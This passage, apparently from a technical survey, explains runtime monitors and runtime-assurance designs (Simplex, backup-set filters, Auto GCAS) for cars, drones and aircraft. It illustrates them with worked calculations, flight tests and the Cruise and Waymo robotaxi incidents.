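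Even a monitorable property may never get a verdict. "The gap is always at least 5 m" is monitorable in the strict sense, but if a car keeps its distance for ever, the monitor never returns "satisfied", because the rule also covers the future. This matters less for the claim that a system is in a safe state now, because a rule about only the present and the past, such as "the gap is at least the stopping distance, and has been since the trip began", has a definite answer at every sample.

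A monitor that reports "not yet known" can sometimes also report the minimum time until a verdict is possible. If a self-test result counts only when it arrives between 5 and 10 seconds after start-up, then 2 seconds after start-up a monitor can report that no verdict is possible for another 3 seconds. Grosen and colleagues proved that a program can calculate such waiting times when a deterministic timed automaton, a state machine with clocks that never has a choice between two moves, expresses the property. They also proved that no program can do so for every property expressed by an automaton that does have such choices.

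### How close to the limit

A monitor can report "violated" only after the system has crossed the limit. Signal temporal logic (STL) can give earlier warning because it works on measured quantities and can return a numerical margin, also called robustness, as well as a verdict. For the rule "distance stays at or above 5 m", the margin of a single sample is the distance minus 5 m, and a negative margin means a violation. Samples of 9, 7 and 6 m have margins of 4, 2 and 1 m. "Always" takes the smallest of these, so the margin of the whole record is 1 m. "Eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

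A margin of 1 m means that errors of less than 1 m in each reading can't have hidden a violation at any of the sampled moments. If the range sensor can be off by 2 m, that margin doesn't show that the car kept its distance. Each new sample can lower the margin but never raise it.

Engineers also have to choose the right quantity to measure. A fixed limit of 5 m ignores speed, so they could instead monitor the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, d − (0.5v + v²/12). At a constant 15 m/s, gaps of 41, 35 and 29 m give margins of 14.75, 8.75 and 2.75 m, and the margin reaches zero at the last moment when the car can still stop. The 5 m rule gives margins of 36, 30 and 24 m for the same readings, and its margin is still above 20 m when the collision becomes unavoidable.

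Margins in different units are harder to interpret. If a rule combines "at least 5 m" with "at most 15 m/s", and the car has 1 m and 0.5 m/s to spare, the formula returns the smaller number, 0.5, although metres and metres per second aren't comparable. Engineers must first scale both margins, for example by dividing each by the smallest amount they consider comfortable, and choosing the scale is a judgement about risk. *RTAMT* (2025) presents a software tool that generates margin monitors for robots and other physical machines.

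### Looking a few seconds ahead

A predictive monitor applies the property to states the system has not reached yet, so it needs a model of how the system and its surroundings will behave. Bollig gives the simple case of a system in which either an error or a harmless event will occur, exactly once, with nothing of interest afterwards. A monitor with this model can confirm that no error will ever occur as soon as it observes the harmless event, because the model rules out a later error. A monitor without the model could never confirm this. If the model is wrong, the verdict may be wrong too.

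Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe a more practical monitor, which warns when a drone and another aircraft are no longer "well clear" of each other. Let s be the other aircraft's horizontal position relative to the drone, and v its relative horizontal velocity. If neither aircraft changes speed or heading, they will be closest after a time

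t = −(s · v)/(v · v).

The monitor calculates how far apart the aircraft will be at that moment. The horizontal test fails if they are already too close or will be within a set time. A similar test covers altitude, and the monitor gives a warning only if both tests fail.

Suppose the other aircraft is 3,000 m east and 400 m north of the drone and is approaching from the east at 100 m/s. Then t is 30 seconds and the distance at closest approach is 400 m. If the limits are 600 m and 35 seconds, the horizontal test fails while the aircraft are 3 km apart. But the warning is unnecessary if the other aircraft was about to turn away, and it may come late if an aircraft that would have passed 2 km away suddenly turns towards the drone.

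A more cautious monitor forecasts a range of outcomes instead of one, as reachability analysis does before operation. Suppose the braking car is 35 m from an obstacle and travelling at 15 m/s. If the obstacle is stationary, the gap in half a second will be 27.5 m, which is still enough to stop. If it is a cyclist riding towards the car at 3 m/s, the gap will be 26 m, which is too short even without counting the cyclist's movement while the car brakes. A monitor that allows for such a cyclist will warn in both cases, and most of its warnings on a quiet road will be false alarms.

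*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses past runs to measure how far a predictor's forecasts were off, and corrects new forecasts accordingly. For example, if 95% of earlier forecasts of the margin were off by less than 2 m, the monitor subtracts 2 m from the current one. The corrected forecast is then too optimistic at most about 5% of the time, provided that the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. Testing a predictor in summer therefore doesn't guarantee this error rate in icy weather.

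### Checking the configuration

All these calculations assume that the car is running the software and settings that engineers assessed, which the car can check in several ways.

At start-up, a trusted program can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the installed files, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. Changing even one bit of a file changes the hash. A match shows that the car has the approved files, but not that they should have been approved. The Waymo release that had cars driving past school buses would have passed. The check should cover the combination of components as well as each one, because the fault in that release came from how they interacted. It should also run again during operation, since a fault can corrupt memory after a clean start.

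Calibration checks compare measurements that ought to agree. If the range reading freezes at 41 m while the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, the speed measured at the wheels shows that the gap should shrink by 1.5 m per sample. After three samples the discrepancy is 4.5 m, so a monitor can report the fault in 0.3 seconds, well before the car is too close to stop. The comparison can't detect the frozen reading when the car is following a vehicle that is also travelling at 15 m/s, because a constant gap is then correct. It also can't reveal an error that affects both measurements equally.

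A heartbeat is a message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the planning software sends one every 100 ms, a monitor can check the rule "each heartbeat is followed by another within 300 ms", which is a request-and-grant property with a deadline. At 15 m/s, the car travels up to 4.5 m before the monitor detects that the messages have stopped. A regular heartbeat doesn't show that the component is working properly, since the part of a program that sends messages can keep running while the part that plans the route is stuck. Self-tests go further by making the component do something with a known result, such as building up brake pressure before the car moves off. A successful brake test shows that the brakes responded at that moment, but it is weaker evidence that they still work an hour later.

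Some configuration errors occur when approved software enters an approved mode at the wrong time. Scott and colleagues worked with a team at NASA's Langley Research Center on monitors that flew on drones and gave advance warning of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without the GPS signal it needs.

### Who verifies the monitor?

A monitor is itself software. If it is faulty, it may fail to report a real violation, or crash and disturb the system it was supposed to protect. CopilotVerifier, built by Scott and colleagues, checks that a monitor's code does what its specification requires, but not that the specification is the right one.

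NASA engineers use a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. A Copilot specification describes streams, which are sequences of values over time, and a compiler translates it into a C program. For example, a simple thermostat averages the last five temperature readings and switches the heating on below 18°C and off above 21°C. In the C program, the stream of readings becomes a ring buffer, an array with five slots in which each new reading overwrites the oldest.

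CopilotVerifier doesn't prove once and for all that the compiler is correct. It produces a separate proof for each C program that the compiler generates, a technique known as translation validation. The proof shows that, given the same inputs, the specification and the C program trigger the same responses with the same values at every step. It also shows that the C program can't crash or, in an optional mode, that it crashes only on inputs for which the specification is undefined too. The proof has three parts:

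1. At the start, the C program's memory holds the same values as the streams.
2. If the two match at any step, they also match at the next one, whatever the input.
3. Whenever they match, both trigger the same responses.

Together, the first two parts imply that the match holds for as long as the monitor runs. Computer scientists call this step-by-step match a bisimulation. CopilotVerifier turns each part into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values could make a formula false. The thermostat requires 5 small proofs for the starting state and 44 for the step from one state to the next. Of those 44, 30 show only that the program stays within the bounds of its array.

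The project took just under a year. The tool has 1,854 lines of code, and the team added 871 lines to an existing Copilot library. The effort was far less than the 20 person-years that the seL4 kernel required, but the tasks are very different. Copilot's C programs contain no loops or recursion, and the team relied on Crucible, a tool for analysing C programs that other engineers had already used to verify industrial cryptographic code.

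CopilotVerifier soon exposed several faults in the Copilot compiler, including code that accessed memory outside its buffers and a sign function that returned 1 for zero in the C program, where the specification required 0. Copilot's developers have since corrected these faults. An earlier method of checking Copilot's output could rule out various arithmetic errors, as *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes, but it couldn't show that a monitor computed the right result.

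The proof still depends on software that nobody has verified to the same standard. The proof covers an intermediate form that Clang, an ordinary C compiler, produces with its optimisations turned off. If engineers turn them on for the version that flies, they rely on Clang to preserve the program's behaviour. By default, CopilotVerifier checks that both programs apply the same decimal arithmetic operations in the same order, but not that rounding leaves the answer accurate. For the Langley drones, the team added randomised tests and memory measurements as evidence that the monitors would not use too much time or memory.

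None of this validates the specification. If someone types 8°C instead of 18°C, CopilotVerifier will prove that the C program correctly leaves the heating off until the room is at 8°C.

### R2U2, a monitor for small computers

A group at Iowa State University develops R2U2, a run-time verification tool, with support from NASA. The name originally stood for Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit. Rozier explains that "realizable" means it can express useful requirements on many platforms, "responsive" means it reports as early as possible, and "unobtrusive" means it fits into a system without upsetting its timing, cost or certification. In *R2U2*, Rozier (2024) lists uses on several unmanned aircraft, a sounding rocket, the humanoid robot Robonaut2 and NASA's Lunar Gateway, a planned space station. On Robonaut2, it ran in the unused space on a chip that controls the robot's knee.

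According to R2U2's *Overview*, specifications use Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic, whose temporal operators have time bounds. Engineers write "at some point between 5 and 20 clock ticks from now" instead of "eventually". Because every bound is finite, each formula gets a definite verdict within a known number of ticks, but "always" means only "for a fixed number of ticks". R2U2 gives a verdict for every tick. If the taxi must pull over within 60 ticks of a request, and a passenger presses the button at tick 100, the verdict for tick 100 arrives by tick 160, or sooner if the taxi has already pulled over.

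Engineers can load a new set of properties while the system is running, for example when a spacecraft enters another phase of its mission, without recompiling R2U2. This avoids a costly software change, but someone has to check the properties as one more part of the configuration. *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) warns that how well run-time monitors work depends heavily on configuring them correctly.

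R2U2's developers have published proofs that its algorithms are correct and stay within stated limits on time and memory, but a programmer can still make a mistake when writing those algorithms in C. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier, in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, reduced that risk with a version in Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) gives a machine-checked account of how to evaluate formulas in R2U2's logic one step at a time. CopilotVerifier provides stronger evidence about C code, since it checks every program that the Copilot compiler generates. Some engineers have also connected R2U2 to systems with learned components. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, for instance, combines it with statistical analysis to monitor a neural network that tracks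 a centreline.

### What a monitor can miss

Even a perfect monitor covers only one run and receives only some of the system's signals. Bollig distinguishes faults that leave no trace in those signals, which no monitor can detect, from faults that always show up eventually but with no limit on the delay. Worn brakes can behave like the second kind, because they produce the same speed and gap readings as good brakes until the driver or the software brakes hard. Suppose the worn brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², and the software first brakes hard when the obstacle is 26.25 m away. The monitor can now measure the weak deceleration, but the car needs about 35.6 m to stop, so the correct verdict comes too late for braking to prevent the collision. Earlier detection would require a different signal, such as pad thickness, or a brake test before the trip.

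Signals can also be noisy, late or missing. Ordinary LTL monitoring treats each "true" or "false" in the record as correct, so a single wrong value can produce a permanent verdict of "violated" or hide a real violation. Researchers are still working out how to include such errors in the theory. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) is a recent attempt.

Errors in the property are harder to notice because the monitor works as specified. A car that never detects a stop arm satisfies the rule "if the bus has its stop arm out, the car is stationary" on every trip, since the condition never applies. When the Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer, a monitor that relied on that answer would have recorded no violation. One that used the car's own cameras might have caught the mistake if the image-processing software had recognised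 the stop arm.

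## When does a monitor with a backup controller keep a system safe?

A monitor alone only reports whether a system is safe. *Run-time assurance* combines the monitor with a mechanism that overrides the system before it crosses a safety limit. Usually, a simple backup controller that engineers have thoroughly verified takes over from a main controller that they haven't. This keeps the system safe only if the backup takes over while it can still keep the system within the limit, so safety depends on how well engineers can predict what the backup will do.

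### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is called Simplex. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name in *ASTM F3269* to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control software safely. In 2001 Sha applied the design to aerospace and described it as using simplicity to control complexity.

The main controller does the normal work and can be almost anything, such as a neural network, a human pilot, or a closed-source commercial autopilot. The backup controller continuously computes its own command, so one is always ready. The monitor compares the machine's state with a boundary, and a switch sends the machine either the main or the backup command.

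Suppose the monitor checks the state ten times a second. Whatever the main controller does, it can move the machine only so far in a tenth of a second. If the boundary leaves at least that much room, the machine will still be in a state from which the backup can keep it safe when control switches over. This argument does not depend on how the main controller computes its commands, so it holds even if that controller is faulty. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety proof gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complicated, and that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change that controller.

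### What engineers still have to verify

Simplex requires proof that the parts around the main controller are safe, instead of the main controller itself. The boundary at which the monitor switches to the backup has to mark the last point where the backup can still keep the system safe. For a fighter in a dive, that point is the lowest height from which a pull-up still clears the terrain.

A wrong state estimate can make the backup controller dangerous. If a failed navigation unit indicates that an upside-down aircraft is upright, a command to pull up will steer it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a hardware and software check on the F-16 that blocks the automatic manoeuvre when a subsystem it needs has failed. The state estimate is harder to verify when it comes from a learned component.

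The boundary also has to allow for delays. If the monitor checks ten times a second, an aircraft flying at 200 m/s travels 20 m between checks, and another 100 m if the backup takes half a second to have any effect.

The backup must work from every state in which the switch might activate it, including the steep bank angles and low speeds that a malfunctioning main controller could produce. It also must not depend on whatever has failed. If both controllers run on one computer, a single crash can stop both.

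Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the main controller. An *unlatched* switch returns it as soon as the state is back inside the boundary. If the main controller keeps driving the state toward the boundary, control can pass back and forth several times a second, which engineers call chatter. A *latched* switch leaves the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the end of a fixed delay or a human operator's approval.

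### A machine-checked proof of the pattern

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved the general Simplex argument in PVS, a theorem prover used at NASA. Let S be the safety property, M the condition that the monitor checks, and G a condition under which the backup is able to take over. If engineers can show three things about their system, the proof guarantees that S always holds:

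1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. If S holds and the main controller runs with at most τ seconds between checks, then S still holds afterwards, and so does M or G.
3. From any state in which G holds, the backup can run for any length of time without breaking S.

A system that returns control to the main controller needs a fourth: M must hold whenever the return rule permits the return.

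One of their examples is a delivery drone that meets another drone head-on in a street between tall buildings. The backup moves the drone sideways with acceleration A until the two are a distance D apart laterally, which takes √(2D/A) seconds. If neither drone flies faster than V, they approach each other at up to 2V, so the backup must take over unless the gap ahead is greater than

D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)).

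With D = 50 m, A = 4 m/s², V = 20 m/s and a check every half second, this comes to 50 + 40 × 5.5 = 270 m. Checking once a second would raise it to 290 m. The main controller can resume once the other drone is more than 50 m behind.

The proof treats the main controller as a black box but relies on the speed limit V, because condition 2 can't be shown without some limit on how far the controller can move the drone in τ seconds. Engineers can enforce such a limit in hardware or by clamping commands, without examining the main software. The proof also assumes that the drone has accurate position data, that checks happen at least every τ seconds, and that the backup performs as modelled. Slagel and colleagues state that they do not address the many difficulties of deploying such a system in industry.

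### Simulating the backup in advance

In the drone example, a short formula gives the boundary. For an aircraft that can roll, climb and turn at once, it may not be possible to write one. The *backup-set method* instead simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, repeatedly during flight.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, set out the mathematics. Let h(x) measure how far state x is from the nearest limit, so that h is negative once the aircraft has broken one. Engineers also choose a small *backup set*, a group of states in which the backup controller can hold the aircraft indefinitely without breaking a limit, and describe it with a function h_b that is zero or positive inside it. Write φ(t, x) for the state that the aircraft reaches after flying the backup manoeuvre for t seconds from x. The safety margin is then

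h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), the smallest value of h(φ(t, x)) for t from 0 to T }.

A state counts as safe if h_I is zero or more, which means that the simulated manoeuvre breaks no limit for T seconds and ends in the backup set.

Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 m/s straight towards a geofence, a line that it must not cross, and the backup is a level 180-degree turn at a bank angle of 60 degrees. The turn has a radius of

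V²/(g tan 60°) = 40,000/(9.81 × 1.73), or about 2,350 m.

If we ignore the time it takes to roll into the bank, the turn brings the aircraft 2,350 m closer to the fence before it begins to move away. An aircraft 3,000 m from the fence passes the check with 650 m to spare, while one 2,000 m away fails. The full turn takes about 37 seconds, so T has to be at least that long. With T = 20 seconds, the simulated turn would cover only 97 degrees, so the aircraft would not reach the backup set and would fail the check at any distance from the fence.

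The set of safe states is *invariant* under the backup, meaning that an aircraft that starts in the set and flies the backup stays in it. Suppose an aircraft passes the test with T = 40 seconds and then flies the backup for 10 seconds. A new 40-second simulation from its present state first repeats the remaining 30 seconds of the old one, which broke no limit and ended in the backup set. For the last 10 seconds the aircraft stays in the backup set, where the backup keeps it within limits by definition, so the new simulation also passes. The same reasoning works for any number of seconds.

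To decide when to switch to the backup, the computer predicts where the main controller's next command would take the aircraft and runs the test from there. If the predicted state passes, the computer carries out the command. If it fails, the backup takes over from the current state, which passed the test one step earlier.

The method is cautious because it considers only one escape manoeuvre. The aircraft 2,000 m from the fence fails the test, but it could still turn away in time by banking at 75 degrees, which reduces its turning radius to about 1,090 m. Some systems check several manoeuvres and wait until only one still works before taking over. Hobbs and colleagues report that a system for avoiding mid-air collisions considers nine.

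They also point out that the backup needn't be perfect, or even verified. If software proposes an escape route and a simulation shows that it is safe, the aircraft can store it. If the software finds no safe route on the next cycle, the aircraft follows the stored one. A neural network could therefore propose the routes. The guarantee depends on the simulation's accuracy and on the aircraft's ability to follow the stored route. A long simulation is more sensitive to errors in the model than a short one. The computer also checks only a finite number of points along the route, so engineers need small steps or slightly stricter limits to rule out a violation between points.

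### Switching, filtering and blending

A switch does nothing until the last moment and then gives the backup full control. That leaves the main controller as much freedom as possible, but the change can be abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car whose only intervention is to brake as hard as it can. They also warn that chatter can wear out actuators.

Filters based on *control barrier functions* intervene more gradually. They limit how fast the safety margin h may shrink:

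rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that engineers choose. As the margin gets smaller, the permitted rate falls towards zero, so the margin never runs out. Imagine a drone whose speed a filter can set directly, with h as its distance from a wall and γ = 0.5 per second. At 40 m from the wall it may approach at up to 20 m/s, and at 10 m at up to 5 m/s. If the pilot asks for 8 m/s, the filter changes nothing until the drone is 16 m away. With several commands to adjust, a small optimisation program finds the permitted combination closest to what the pilot wanted.

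In simulations by Hobbs and colleagues, filters of this kind stayed slightly further from the limit than switches did, and their commands changed smoothly, but they need more computing. When the margin comes from a simulated backup, the filter must also calculate how every point on the simulated path would shift if the present state were slightly different. For an aircraft model with eight variables, it must calculate an 8 × 8 table of sensitivities at every point.

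Singletary and colleagues avoid this calculation by mixing the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × main + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh_I) inside the safe set.

Far from the boundary, λ is almost zero, so the main controller's command goes through almost unchanged. It rises to 1 at the boundary, where only the backup's command remains. The constant β sets how late the shift to the backup comes.

Suppose h_I is measured in seconds and β is 0.5 per second. A pilot commands a roll of 60 degrees per second towards the fence while the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it. With a margin of 2 seconds, λ is 0.37 and the aircraft still rolls towards the fence at about 34 degrees per second. When the margin falls to 0.2 seconds, λ is 0.90 and the aircraft rolls away at about 3 degrees per second.

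Blending keeps the aircraft in the safe set because the aircraft can leave only by crossing the boundary, where the backup has full control and its manoeuvre never takes the aircraft out. Further inside, averaging two sensible commands can produce a bad one. If the pilot steers left around a tower and the backup steers right, an equal mixture flies straight at the tower, though the backup will have full control by the time the aircraft reaches the boundary. This guarantee assumes that λ adjusts continuously. A real computer updates λ in steps, so engineers have to leave some margin inside the boundary.

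### The F-16 tests

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested their blended filter, Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software. Five flights from Edwards Air Force Base covered 14 test points. As far as the team knows, this was the first use of a method based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. An earlier version had stopped a small quadrotor flying at over 100 km/h before it crossed a geofence.

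A human pilot flew every test and deliberately tried to break the limits. Guardrails is also meant to supervise AI pilots, which can fly the X-62, and the theorem covers a wide class of main controllers, but no AI pilot took part in these tests. A determined human is a reasonable stand-in for a badly behaved controller in some respects, but an AI pilot might issue faster or stranger sequences of commands than any person would.

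The filter adjusted two commands, roll rate and load factor (the g-force the pilot feels). Its backup was the level 180-degree turn described above, in whichever direction was shorter. The simple aircraft model behind it treated the F-16 as a point mass with no wind, assumed the nose always pointed exactly along the flight path, and left out changes in airspeed.

In the altitude test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then descend through the floor. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In the geofence test, the filter turned the aircraft parallel to the fence and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot commanded hard rolls towards it. Later tests combined the limits. In one, the aircraft flew along the fence at a bank of 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle takes about 3.9 g,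 just under the 4 g limit. Another test lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to break through the limits.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate on the 14 test points. Their altitude and geofence data support this, but their load-factor data do not. The limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and in several tests the measured load factor exceeded a limit by a fraction of a g, even though the load factor that the filter commanded never did.

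The cause was a mismatch between the model and the aircraft. For load factor, the filter clamped the command at the limit instead of using the backup-set method. This is enough if the aircraft responds like the model, in which the actual load closes a fixed fraction of the gap to the commanded load in each short interval and so never passes it. The real actuators have more complicated dynamics, and the load overshot. Singletary and colleagues suggest clamping the command a little below the limit or using a better actuator model. The overshoot was small and probably did not harm the pilot, but the guarantee failed on a real aircraft, despite correct mathematics, because one of its assumptions was false.

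Even 14 clean results from independent, equally difficult tests would show with 95% confidence only that the filter fails less than about 19% of the time.

In the flights, blending also made the aircraft bob up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because λ rose and fell as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The team accepted the bobbing because a sharper rise in λ would have reduced it but left the pilot with less control. Near the altitude floor, the filter intervened earlier than necessary. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which the filter could not have predicted because its model had no equation for airspeed. Singletary, the lead author, is also chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology, so an independent replication would be valuable.

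### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-known run-time assurance system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which saved a student F-16 pilot who had lost consciousness in May 2016. It predicts the aircraft's recovery path and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. It has a latched switch and a single backup manoeuvre, which pilots recognise from their training.

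*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and that the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin and NASA. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The two counts probably date from different years. The F-35 received the system in 2019.

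Each save is good evidence that the system works in the situation it was designed for, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little other chance of surviving. But a count of saves isn't enough to calculate how often the system fails, which also requires the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. The count therefore can't confirm the claim by AFRL, one of the system's developers, that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths.

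Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. A pilot can also interrupt a manoeuvre or turn the system off. Each of these exceptions avoids a danger or a nuisance, but Auto GCAS gives no protection while it applies.

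The designers had good reason to worry about needless interventions. One pilot said in a study that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. When emergencies are rare, false pull-ups can outnumber necessary ones. If a pilot needed rescuing once in 200,000 flight hours and the system pulled up needlessly once in 2,000, there would be 100 false pull-ups for every necessary one.

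In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention stops being a nuisance. From the results, the designers concluded that an automatic pull-up would not bother an alert pilot if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. This leaves little room for errors in the terrain map, the navigation and the predicted path, which all have to fit within that time. In the dive of May 2016, the F-16 was losing more than 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to at least 1,350 feet of height. A second setting, for pilots who fly low on purpose, reduces the safety buffers further but gives less protection.

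The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on the machine. A lift door that reopens for no reason delays people by a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to keep it from closing on someone. An unnecessary 5 g pull-up in an aircraft could ruin a mission or injure someone on board.

### What the standards ask for

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published its first standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017, and a second edition in 2021. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the second edition, wrote while it was still being balloted that the monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the level of assurance that the main controller's job would normally require. If a failure in that job could be catastrophic, all three need the most demanding level. The savings come from not having to bring the main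 controller up to the same level.

The standard also requires that every condition in which the main controller will operate be covered by a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, engineers must add it or prohibit operation in that condition. An aircraft may have several monitors and backups, but exactly one can have control at any moment, so the aircraft may have to break one limit to stay within another. For example, Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first and might cross a geofence while climbing away from the ground.

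In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) set out NASA's preliminary, non-binding recommendations, which are meant to inform regulators. They recommend that engineers verify the backup from any state in which it might have to take over, and make sure that whatever disables the main controller can't also disable the monitor or the backup. The conditions engineers assume during design must match those in which the system will fly.

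The two documents disagree about how much assurance the main controller needs. The ASTM standard supports using functions that have not gone through the usual assurance process, although it warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor design. Brat and Pai hold that the usual obligations still apply to the main controller, because safety has to be demonstrated for the whole system and a better main controller adds a layer of defence.

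A simple calculation supports Brat and Pai. Suppose the backup fails once in every 10,000 times the monitor calls on it. If the main controller causes one such call per flight hour, the backup will fail when called about once in 10,000 hours. Meeting the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would require the main controller to cause no more than one call in 100,000 hours, and someone would have to produce evidence that it stays within that limit.

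This also limits one of the main benefits of run-time assurance, that operators can update the main controller without repeating the safety proof. The proof that the backup works remains valid after an update, but if the new version needs rescuing twice as often, rescues will also fail twice as often, even though the monitor and backup have not changed.

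## Is the state that the system falls back to safe?

A backup controller can be no safer than the state it leads to. For most automated road vehicles that state is a standstill, which engineers call the *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 explicitly excludes safety from its scope. The description covers a car stopped in the fast lane at night as well as one parked in an empty lay-by.

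In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a *minimal risk condition*. He regrets that SAE may instead rename the term *mitigated risk condition*. The new name would be more accurate, but on its own it would still let developers count any stop as a success.

### Machines that cannot stop

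An aircraft in flight cannot fall back to a standstill. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can shut down after a fault, and *fail-operational* if it has to keep working. An airliner that loses one of its two engines must fly on with the other until it reaches a runway, which may be hours away. To prove that it is safe after the fault, engineers have to show that the remaining engine, controls and instruments are enough to fly it for that long, and that whatever stopped the first engine won't stop the second.

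The Ariane 5 failure shows that a fail-safe reaction in one part of a machine can be dangerous when the machine as a whole can't stop. Shutting down a faulty inertial unit makes sense if errors come from random hardware failures, because a working backup can take over, but Ariane 5's backup had the same fault.

A driverless car falls somewhere in between. In a technical review filed with a California regulator, Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, ranked faults in five degraded states. In the first, which covers the mildest faults, the car finishes its shift. In the second, it completes its trip under tighter limits and returns to the depot. In the third, it pulls over at the side of the road. In the fourth, a secondary driving system slows the car to a stop while steering it away from places such as junctions. In the fifth, the main driving system has failed completely and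 the car stops quickly in its lane.

So the more of the car that has failed, the less safe its stopping place is likely to be. The car also has to keep driving while it pulls over. If crossing two lanes takes 15 seconds, it needs working sensors and steering for those 15 seconds, for the same reason that the airliner needs its second engine.

### A car that moved off with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped about 1.8 seconds after first contact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

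Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical causes, traced the second movement to a mistake about where the impact had been. The car's software had registered a collision and, when choosing a response, allowed for the possibility that the object was a person, as it did for anything that wasn't a vehicle. It located the impact using the positions of tracked objects just before contact, when the car's lidar (its laser range sensors) had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view. The tracked position was wrong, so the software classified a frontal collision as a side impact.

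A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. A side impact triggered a milder response, which was to move to the outermost lane and stop there. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on.

Exponent found no sign of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. A monitor that checks for broken components would therefore have detected nothing when the car set off. Yet the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible in the camera images the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

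A fault monitor that checked the wheels cut the dragging short. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The car entered a degraded state and began to stop 5.8 seconds after first contact, then came to rest three seconds later. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The monitor responded to the wheel's abnormal rotation, and nothing in the software represented a person under the car.

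Cruise had documents justifying where its cars were allowed to pull over, but evidence that the kerb is a safe place to stop doesn't show that it is safe to drive there. Cruise also needed evidence that the collision detector could locate a person whom the car's own body hid from the lidar, or that the car would stay put when the detector couldn't. An object that may be a person and has just disappeared from tracking is a strong reason to stay put. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

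Koopman recommends that the car stay still until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath, is clear, and that it wait briefly for remote help. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that earlier public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to get them out of the way quickly. He advises reading the review as the available account most favourable to Cruise, since Cruise paid for it and parts are redacted.

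Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month. NHTSA quotes the company as saying the software could make a car try to pull over when it should have remained stationary.

### Waiting for an answer at a dark junction

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused the opposite problem, with cars staying still for too long. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), nearly a third of the city lost power, and traffic lights went dark across major routes. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes also asks a remote human to confirm that its choice is the safest.

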